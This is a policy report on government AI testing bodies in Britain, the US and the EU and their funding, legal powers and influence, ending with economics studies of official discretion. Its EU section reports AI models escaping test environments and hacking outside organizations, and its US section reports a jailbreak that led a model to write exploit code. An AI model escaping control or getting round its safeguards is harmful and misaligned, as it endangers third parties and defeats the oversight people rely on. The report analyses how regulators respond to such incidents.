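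Ministers sent mixed signals in autumn 2026. At Labour's conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but the law does not forbid the developer to train a model. Even a ban on training in Britain would not give the institute access to models that companies train in America.

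By October 12 Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, pointed out that the accompanying plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told IT Pro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that even a duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and that it might apply to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to AI companies. Later that month Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (PoliticsHome), credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but asked whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

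In his October speech Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has more than a hundred experts but no law to enforce, and Burnham's announcements in November did not change that. The cybersecurity bill he promised to pass sets rules for essential services, data centers and companies that manage other organizations' computer systems, including a requirement to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Downing Street did not mention any power for the institute to demand a model.

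## Why has the US center had less influence?

The US center should have an easier job than the UK institute, because most of the leading AI companies are headquartered in the US and must obey its government. Yet when the US government forced two AI models off the market in June 2026, its testing center had only a small part in the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published the following month, described the center as "sidelined".

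### How the center lost ground

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, and the institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies, so it suited an institute that would test models by agreement. But a warning from the institute's testers normally had to pass through the head of NIST and the commerce secretary before it reached the White House.

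No statute protected the institute when President Trump took office in January 2025. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes an order from Trump's first week that treated Biden's AI policy as an obstacle to American leadership. In February the administration moved to dismiss federal employees on probation, who are recent hires with little job protection. This threatened much of the institute's staff because the institute was barely a year old. The institute survived, and it continued testing models after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025.

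The US center's leadership became unstable in April 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had been director for four days when the White House made him resign. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. Officials could reasonably worry about a former employee testing Anthropic's models, but they could have kept him out of those tests. Removing him may also have discouraged other experts from joining, since many people who can do this work have worked for an AI company.

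Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months, for unclear reasons. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became the center's acting director.

The White House also restricted what the center could tell the public. The Commerce Department announced the center's testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft on May 5 and deleted the announcement within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. A Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that White House officials had ordered the deletion while they finished an executive order on AI security.

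Trump signed that order on June 2. By the following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. Some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center already did. A national-security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but not the center.

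The center stopped publishing reports, though it kept testing models and advising other agencies. Publication is one of the few ways a body without legal powers can apply pressure, because a public finding can warn customers, embarrass a company or prompt questions in Congress. Members of Congress were asking in August why the reports had stopped, and by November the center had still not resumed them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The need for secrecy does not seem to justify a complete halt, since the UK institute continued to publish findings about American models during those months. A short pause would have been easy to defend, because some findings could help attackers and agencies might have needed time to agree on what to withhold.

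### The money

Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which usually helps agencies upgrade their computer systems. The loan covers two years, so the center has about $15 million to spend this year. Its budget will fall to $10 million when the loan runs out, unless Congress provides more, and repayments could reduce it further.

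Published comparisons with Britain seem to disagree because some count the loan and others don't. Transformer counts it and puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's. The Associated Press counts only the annual $10 million and puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Six times the $15 million total with the loan is $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million. The UK institute's £66 million is roughly in that range at recent exchange rates, so both ratios describe the same gap.

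The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff as the US center, according to Transformer. It therefore has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. Some of the extra money probably goes to computing power and outside research, so we can't infer from it how much better British salaries are.

More money would help. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that the center needed resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the center into law, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year.

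The center has run dozens of evaluations despite its small budget, and Transformer reports that many people think it has some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A lack of money limits how many models the center can test and how thoroughly, but it does not explain why officials would ignore the results.

The center may also have found fewer problems than the UK institute. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the British testers had found and none that the center had found. This is fairly good evidence that the British work was more useful to the companies, but the center may have reported problems privately. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude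 Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that findings from government researchers had led it to change its defenses, so testers can affect a product without getting much public credit.

### The decision on Mythos and Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems, while the public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks.

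Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House, according to Politico reporting summarized in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Fortune (2026) reported that he had phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

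Accounts of the next day, Friday, June 12, conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also blamed the company's response.

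At about 5:30 p.m., the government sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone that night.

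*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have mattered less. The center's director was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the first discussions.

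The center played at least a small part. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before the shutdown. The Monday after the order, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials.

The center could have helped answer the main technical question, which was how much the jailbreak would let an attacker do that other tools did not already allow. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. The company had a strong commercial interest in that result, so an independent check would have been valuable.

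The only public account of the center's findings also comes from Anthropic, which says that researchers from the center tested both the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say whether they tested the original ones before June 12, so officials acted either despite a favorable finding or without waiting for one. Either way, the order did not rest on the center's judgment, unless the center had also reached an unfavorable conclusion that nobody has made public. A favorable finding would not prove that the order was wrong, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

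Officials may also have acted out of fear that China could gain access to the model and copy it, as Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported. If so, the center's tests of Fable's safeguards would have addressed only part of the problem. Hoefer cautions that this account had a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue with it. He also notes that most of the public record is secondhand and comes from people with a stake in how others see the dispute.

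Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. The center's tests of the new safeguards may have given officials a technical reason to lift the controls, so the center could have influenced the end of the restrictions more than the start. But Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles, who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access, and there is no public evidence that the test results changed anyone's mind.

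The feud with Anthropic does not fully explain why officials paid the center so little attention. The center also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI was publicly calling for a stronger center.

### How much does procedure explain?

Most of the center's setbacks did not come from the rules on how it hires or buys:

| Date | Setback | Main cause |
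|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024–2026 | Appropriation stays at $10 million a year | Money |
| November 2024–August 2025 | Nine months to sign up outside testers | Procedure and politics |
| February 2025 | Threat to probationary staff | Politics |
| June 2025 | First change of name and direction | Politics |
| April 2026 | White House removes Burns | Politics |
| May–June 2026 | White House has an announcement deleted and stops published assessments | Politics |
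| June 2026 | Officials restrict Mythos and Fable with little input from the center | Politics and legal power |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns | Unclear |

Some of the political and procedural causes are hard to separate. Probation rules made the institute's new employees easier to dismiss, but an administration that wanted to keep them could have done so. The center's shortage of money is partly political, because Congress decides its funding. Procedure also played some part, since a House rule kept a committee from authorizing more than $20 million a year.

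The US center and the UK institute both lack legal power, but their situations differ because the US government already had export laws that it used to restrict two models within a day. That power belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, which had no legal duty to consult the center or follow its advice.

Federal rules on hiring, pay and purchasing explain part of why the center does less work than the UK institute, but very little of why its findings have so little influence inside government. If the center had been exempt from all of those rules, it could have recruited more testers and brought in outside specialists months earlier. But the White House could still have removed Burns and stopped the reports, and officials could still have issued the June order without asking for the center's opinion.

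These problems may be connected, since faster hiring might have helped the center produce better results, make more allies and become harder to ignore. The UK institute seems to have gained freedom this way. But a stronger record would probably have helped the US center only if senior officials had wanted independent advice. The center did recruit Burns, the kind of specialist whom flexible hiring rules are supposed to attract, and the White House dismissed him anyway.

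The center might have had more influence if the Commerce Department had been required to obtain a written assessment from it before restricting a model. This rule would have guaranteed the testers a hearing, which fits McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's argument that procedures affect policy by determining whom an agency must listen to. The rule need not have caused a long delay in June, since the center seems to have already tested the model. But it would need an exception for emergencies, and officials who thought they faced a national security threat would probably have used that exception.

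Hoefer also argues that a series of urgent orders can gradually become a policy without the public comment that usually precedes a regulation. The government can issue each order quickly, but companies cannot tell what will prompt the next one, and the center has no regular opportunity to contribute evidence.

### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center, which by then had "Super Intelligence" in its name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two anonymous former officials and did not identify the office. The center still seems to be formally part of NIST. The AP calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department but also says that the head of its "parent institute" is the center's acting director.

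Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. This is hard to rule out. The center has no permanent director to resist pressure, and because it no longer publishes reports, outsiders could not easily tell if someone had softened a conclusion. An informal arrangement may also leave little record of who asked for what. Cairncross's office has shown little openness about its own work, declining to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

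Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The June decision partly supports them, because the people who mattered then were those with access to the White House. Britain's experience does too, since Jade Leung's second job as the prime minister's adviser gave the UK institute a direct way to bring him its findings. But the British government announced that job publicly, and the institute kept publishing.

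The center is also less independent than its place in the Commerce Department suggests. The White House had already removed one director and stopped the reports while the center formally answered to NIST. Reporting directly to the White House may therefore increase political control only slightly, and it could give the testers a better chance of being heard. That would depend on who receives their findings and whether that person wants to hear bad news. A bigger budget is less certain, since Congress would have to approve any lasting increase.

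The government now also has a more powerful AI body than the center. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency updated in September, also describes its AI work as "super intelligence efforts". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three other officials, who include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, but not the center's acting director.

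The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It began work in mid-October with a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The June order suggests that companies should take such a request seriously, because other parts of the government can use export controls against them. Clayton and Michael both come from national security, so the force may give that side of government still more say over AI models. The force could also become the senior audience that the center has lacked, but nothing published so far defines a role for the center in it.

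Private auditors may take over some of the center's work. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on September 29, promising to set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and create an independent committee to supervise the checks. As of early December, they wanted the committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role this leaves for government testing. One reason to keep government testing is that companies cannot choose who does it, whereas they can limit what their own auditors see and stop hiring them. But companies can still refuse to give the center a model, and as of November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were keeping their promises.

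## What do the European AI Office and other national institutes show?

Since August 2, 2026, the European AI Office has had legal powers that the British and American testers lack. It can demand documents and access to models from AI companies, order changes, and fine companies that refuse. But it hires under the European Commission's ordinary staff rules, so its record gives some idea of how far legal powers can make up for slow hiring.

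### Part of the Commission

The European Commission (2024) created the AI Office by a decision in January 2024, placing it inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and under that department's annual management plan. The office is not a separate legal entity. References to the AI Office in the EU's AI Act are references to the Commission, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*.

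The office's main powers concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers. The office can require a company to hand over documents and information about a model. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access to the model, including its source code. If the office then finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market.

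The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can also settle a case by making a company's promises legally binding, as it does in competition cases. The Commission imposes the fines itself, which avoids a weakness of the EU's data protection law. That law relies on 27 national authorities for enforcement, and some of them are short of resources.

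Companies have had to follow the rules on these models since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them. It relied on a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

### Staff and money

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and it agreed the 2021–27 plan before the AI Office existed. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission expected no additional money for the office under that plan. The Commission thought the office would need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission.

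By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It seems to have missed that target. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

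The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit do most of the enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put their combined staff at 71. Days before the enforcement powers took effect, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. That is fewer than Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit, perhaps because the two counts included different people.

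Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two AI units needed at least 200 people. Virkkunen had promised to build a team of that size to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to the European Business Review. The Commission hopes to hire about 40 more people for the units in 2027. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, they will have about 111 people, just over half of Voss's minimum.

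### Hiring under EU rules

The European Commission employs permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents. The roughly 40 new posts at the AI Office are all for contract agents, according to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. The recruits are formally classed as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although some will test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

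Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test run by the EU's recruitment office. They had to express interest by September 8, 2026, for jobs that will come up during 2027, so successful applicants could wait about four to sixteen months. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment if the EU's budget negotiations go badly. Hiring therefore depends on funding as well as procedure, since managers cannot promise a job before they know they can pay for it.

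Pay is another obstacle. Transformer found recent job adverts offering between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with the UK institute, but the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer anything like the British technical allowance. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. At least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

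The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI researchers, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that very few experts have European nationality. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The European Commission (2026) encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, but hires strictly on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, suspects there is an implicit political wish for diversity but no fixed rule. If so, the balancing resembles the "folk law" that Pahlka found in American agencies, and the Commission could relax it without changing any law.

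The European Commission took 19 months to choose a lead scientific adviser on AI after applications closed in December 2024. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported in May 2025 that the post was still empty despite "dozens of applications". The Commission announced its choice, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, at the end of July 2026 (*EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, The Brussels Times), when the Code of Practice had been in use for a year. It is unclear whether the hiring rules or disagreement over the candidates caused the delay.

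The rules make good hires slower and rarer, but the office has still made some. Its safety unit hired Jan Brauner, an AI researcher from Oxford, and specialists from Google and the UK institute.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its new powers around the time two AI companies disclosed hacks by their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

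The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

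In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes. By late November it had sent further questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes. The office asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January.

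As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has used only the mildest of its three powers. This is not unusually slow for the Commission, which opened a case against X within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act in 2023 but fined nobody in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants the office to act early, thinks the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

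The office may also be cautious for political reasons. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Officials who might be blamed for starting a trade dispute have a reason to ask more questions before accusing a company. The office says it wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers. There is no direct evidence that American pressure has delayed a case.

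It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and both companies' models escaped during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would apply the rules during testing only if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The companies may well challenge that reading.

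Unlike the UK institute, the AI Office does not need a company's agreement to test its model. But according to the official, this power may begin only when the model is on sale in Europe, which would limit the office's use as a substitute for pre-deployment testing.

### More work from the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. The change was a relief to companies but added to the AI Office's work.

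Under the amendment, only the office supervises AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and the courts. If a national authority asks the office to act against a system it supervises, the office must say within four months whether it will. The Commission must also check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale.

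The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gave the office more powers over these systems, including on-site inspections and repeated fines until a company complies. It also added procedure by setting conditions on each power and forbidding the office to use its more general powers to get around them. For example, Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a "simple" request for information about one of these systems, so the office has to issue a formal decision to compel an answer. Such safeguards are reasonable when a company could face a large fine, but each one takes lawyers and case handlers time.

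The Commission estimated in its original proposal, published by the Council of the EU, that the new duties would need 53 full-time staff, three-quarters of the number now working in the two enforcement units. The office could move only 15 people from other tasks, so it would need to hire 38 more. The recruitment planned for 2027 would barely cover these 38 hires, so the teams that supervise the most advanced models would grow little. The final law differs from the proposal, so the number of staff needed may be higher or lower.

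Members of the European Parliament wanted the office to have adequate staff and money, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Their support therefore did not commit the EU to pay for these resources.

### Can legal power replace staff?

Legal power solves the problem the UK institute had with Mythos 5.1. The AI Office can demand access to a model on the European market and fine a company that refuses.

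Someone still has to run the tests and check the answers, however. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, The Future Society and other campaign groups pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used. A company that knows more about its model than the regulator does could answer every question and still omit important information.

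The law gives the office partial substitutes for staff. The office has a panel of 60 independent scientists and can appoint experts from it to evaluate a model, though Christoph warns that few people are qualified to do this. The threat of a fine can also reduce the office's work, because companies that expect enforcement may write better documentation and fix problems before the office opens a case. But this works only if companies believe that the office has enough staff to carry out the threat.

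So far, legal power seems to have given the AI Office more information but not a faster way to judge it. The UK institute published its tests of Mythos Preview six days after the announcement, whereas in December the office was still assessing answers about the July escapes. The comparison is a little unfair, since a finding that may lead to a fine needs stronger evidence than a technical report. Four months is also too short to show what the office's powers can achieve.

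### Seven other designs

Other governments have set up quite different arrangements, without the power to compel companies to share their models. France has less need of that power because the AI Act already gives it to the Commission.

| Country | Host | Start | Money announced | Early work or plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, with several ministries involved | February 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | Guides to testing and attacking AI systems |
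| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | About US$37 million, in 2022 | Research and joint tests with other institutes |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | – | Research and evaluations |
| Canada | Federal innovation department, with research partners | November 2024 | C$50 million | Research, partly through grants |
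| France | Network of existing public bodies, with no new legal entity | Early 2025 | – | Evaluations by its members |
| India | Hub linked to universities and other partners | Announced January 2025 | – | Research projects at partner institutions |
| Australia | Industry department | Due early 2026 | A$29.9 million | Testing, monitoring and sharing information |

The amounts for Singapore and Canada come from Araujo and colleagues, and the Australian one from hey.paris, a personal blog. A dash marks a missing figure and does not mean the institute has little money. The sums are hard to compare because Singapore's funding went to a research center two years before the government gave the center its safety role, and the others cover different periods. Even so, the UK institute gets more in a year than either Canada or Australia promised in total.

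Headcounts would be even less comparable. In a network such as the French one, the member organizations employ the people who do the testing, so the institute could have very few staff of its own but considerable capacity. Counting partners' staff could overstate capacity, because a partner may list a researcher who spends most of the week on something else.

Opening dates give only weak evidence that institutes outside ministries start faster by using a host organization's staff, buildings and hiring rules. South Korea announced its plan in May 2024 and opened its institute inside a research organization six months later. Canada, whose institute belongs to a government department, took seven months after announcing its plan that April. Singapore probably had the easiest start because it gave the new role to an existing center. Reusing an organization may therefore save more time than placing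 the institute outside a ministry. However, an institute can open long before it is able to test a frontier model.

An institute hosted by a university plausibly has less influence than one inside a department, because its findings go through more steps before they reach a minister. However, the British and American cases show that being inside a department does not guarantee influence. Japan's arrangement, in which a technical agency does the daily work and ministries help direct it, may be a sensible compromise. The drawback is that several ministries may have to agree on what that work should be.

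Testing the idea properly would require knowing when each institute got access to models, what it found, and whether a company or minister changed anything as a result. Opening dates and founding budgets cannot show this. When Araujo and colleagues compared the institutes in 2024, they could not tell whether Singapore's center had come to resemble the British and American ones, and Canada had published no updates about its own. Those judgments are two years old and may no longer hold.

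Location also complicates comparisons between institutes with different host bodies. Unlike Britain and the United States, Australia imports its most advanced models, so hey.paris asks whether its institute will see them only after their release elsewhere. If so, the delay may have little to do with the institute being in the industry department. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including the AI Act and the UK institute, and warned that so few cases can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes. The same caution applies to comparing institutes that differ in host, funding, legal power and distance from AI companies all at once.

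## Do officials with more discretion get better results?

There are too few AI safety institutions to test statistically whether more discretion improves their work. But governments build thousands of roads and make millions of purchases, and economists have used records of this work to compare officials who had more discretion with those who had less. The results mostly favor discretion, which made public work faster or cheaper in several countries, though in some places it also helped companies with political connections.

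### Projects in Nigeria

Rasul and Rogger (2013) studied 4,700 projects run by the Nigerian civil service. Independent engineers assessed how complete each project was and how good the work was, so the study did not have to rely on officials' own reports. The researchers also surveyed the 63 organizations responsible about how they managed their staff.

Rasul and Rogger's working paper, *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, found that completion rates were 18% higher when an organization gave its officials one standard deviation more autonomy. If autonomy follows a bell curve, an organization one standard deviation above average gives its officials more autonomy than about five in six organizations do. The version they published in 2018 reported lower completion rates where organizations relied more on incentives and monitoring.

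The main weakness is that these management practices were not assigned at random. A competent organization may earn more autonomy, and a failing one may attract more monitoring. Either would make autonomy look more useful than it is. The large number of projects doesn't solve this, because the comparison is still between 63 organizations.

IGC (2014), the research center behind the study, added that autonomy helped most in organizations where more officials reported seeing corruption. This may be because autonomy limits corrupt supervisors' power to hold up a project and demand something for letting it go ahead, even though it could also make it easier for dishonest officials to steal.

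### An experiment in Punjab

Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat avoided the problem of comparing unlike organizations by running a field experiment with government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. They gave some officers more authority over their purchases and offered bonuses for good performance to some. According to *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020), the main result was that prices fell when decisions moved from the officers' monitors to the officers themselves, and bonuses had less effect.

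Autonomy helped more where the office that had to approve purchases tended to delay them, and bonuses worked better where it did not.

Suppose, for example, that an officer's carelessness or dishonesty adds 10% to prices when another office checks the purchases and 15% when nobody does. If the checking office is slow, suppliers might charge another 8% because they have to wait for their money. Prices are then 18% too high with the checks and 15% too high without them, so giving the officer autonomy saves money. If the checking office is prompt and its delays add only 1%, prices are 11% too high with the checks, so removing them would raise prices.

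The same reasoning explains the bonuses. An officer can respond to a bonus only if the price depends on how hard he works. If most of the extra cost comes from someone else's delays, he can bargain hard and still pay too much.

The experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than the Nigerian study, but it covered routine purchases, for which researchers can compare the prices that different officers paid for similar items. It also tested different levels of checking under only one set of local institutions. Before copying the reform, a government would need to know whether its own approving offices were more like the slow ones or the prompt ones.

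### Choosing builders in Italy

Italian law normally requires public bodies to award building contracts above a certain value through an open auction. Below that value, officials can more easily choose which companies to invite. *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2016) uses a large database of public works to compare contracts on either side of the threshold. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that projects just below the threshold are much like those just above it, except that officials have more discretion below it.

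Discretion made it more likely that the same company would win repeatedly, but it did not make outcomes worse and may have improved them. These results held after the researchers accounted for corruption and court efficiency in each region.

Repeated wins might mean favoritism, or officials might have been rehiring builders who had done good work. According to Decarolis and colleagues, Italian officials could not give a bid extra points for the company's past performance. Inviting a builder back was therefore one of the few ways to reward good work.

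The method is weaker if officials can choose which side of the limit a project falls on, because contracts on the two sides may then differ in more than the rules that apply to them. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that many Italian public bodies adjusted the value of contracts to stay just below such limits. Only bodies led by appointed rather than elected officials did this. In 2021 Decarolis and colleagues reported sorting around every threshold in their own Italian data, but in their 2023 revision they wrote that they had detected no such distortions.

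### Discretion and corruption in Italy

Decarolis and colleagues looked for corruption more directly. They had records of more than 200,000 contracts for public buildings and roads from 2000 to 2016. Italy's domestic intelligence agency checked the owners and managers of the winning companies against a confidential police database. The researchers called a company "investigated" if the police had formally investigated at least one of these people for corruption or a related crime. Investigated companies won 17% of the contracts.

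Among contracts awarded by the same public body, investigated companies were no more likely to win when officials invited the bidders themselves than in an open auction, as long as officials invited at least the legal minimum number. When officials invited fewer than that, an investigated company's chance of winning rose by 1.9 percentage points, or about 11%. It rose by 1 point, or about 6%, when officials judged bids on quality as well as price, because they could choose criteria that suited a favored company.

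Italy gave its officials much more freedom during this period. In the early 2000s, they could normally invite bidders only for contracts below €300,000, but by 2011 the limit was €1 million. The share of contracts awarded this way rose from 10% in 2006 to 60% in 2012, and officials invited enough companies in 83% of these. Decarolis and colleagues calculated that the change increased the number of investigated winners by only 0.05%, while discretion reduced delays by 14%. The average project in their data took 63% longer than planned, so a project planned for 100 days would take about 154 days with discretion instead of 163.

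However, public bodies paid more when officials had more discretion. Companies bid by offering a discount on the maximum price the public body will pay, and the average discount was 18%. In the 2021 version, the discount was 4 percentage points smaller in the two kinds of contract that investigated companies won more often. On a project with a ceiling of €1 million, the government would pay about €860,000 instead of €820,000. The researchers think the extra money bought better builders, and cost overruns were no larger, but they had no measure of the quality of the finished buildings and roads.

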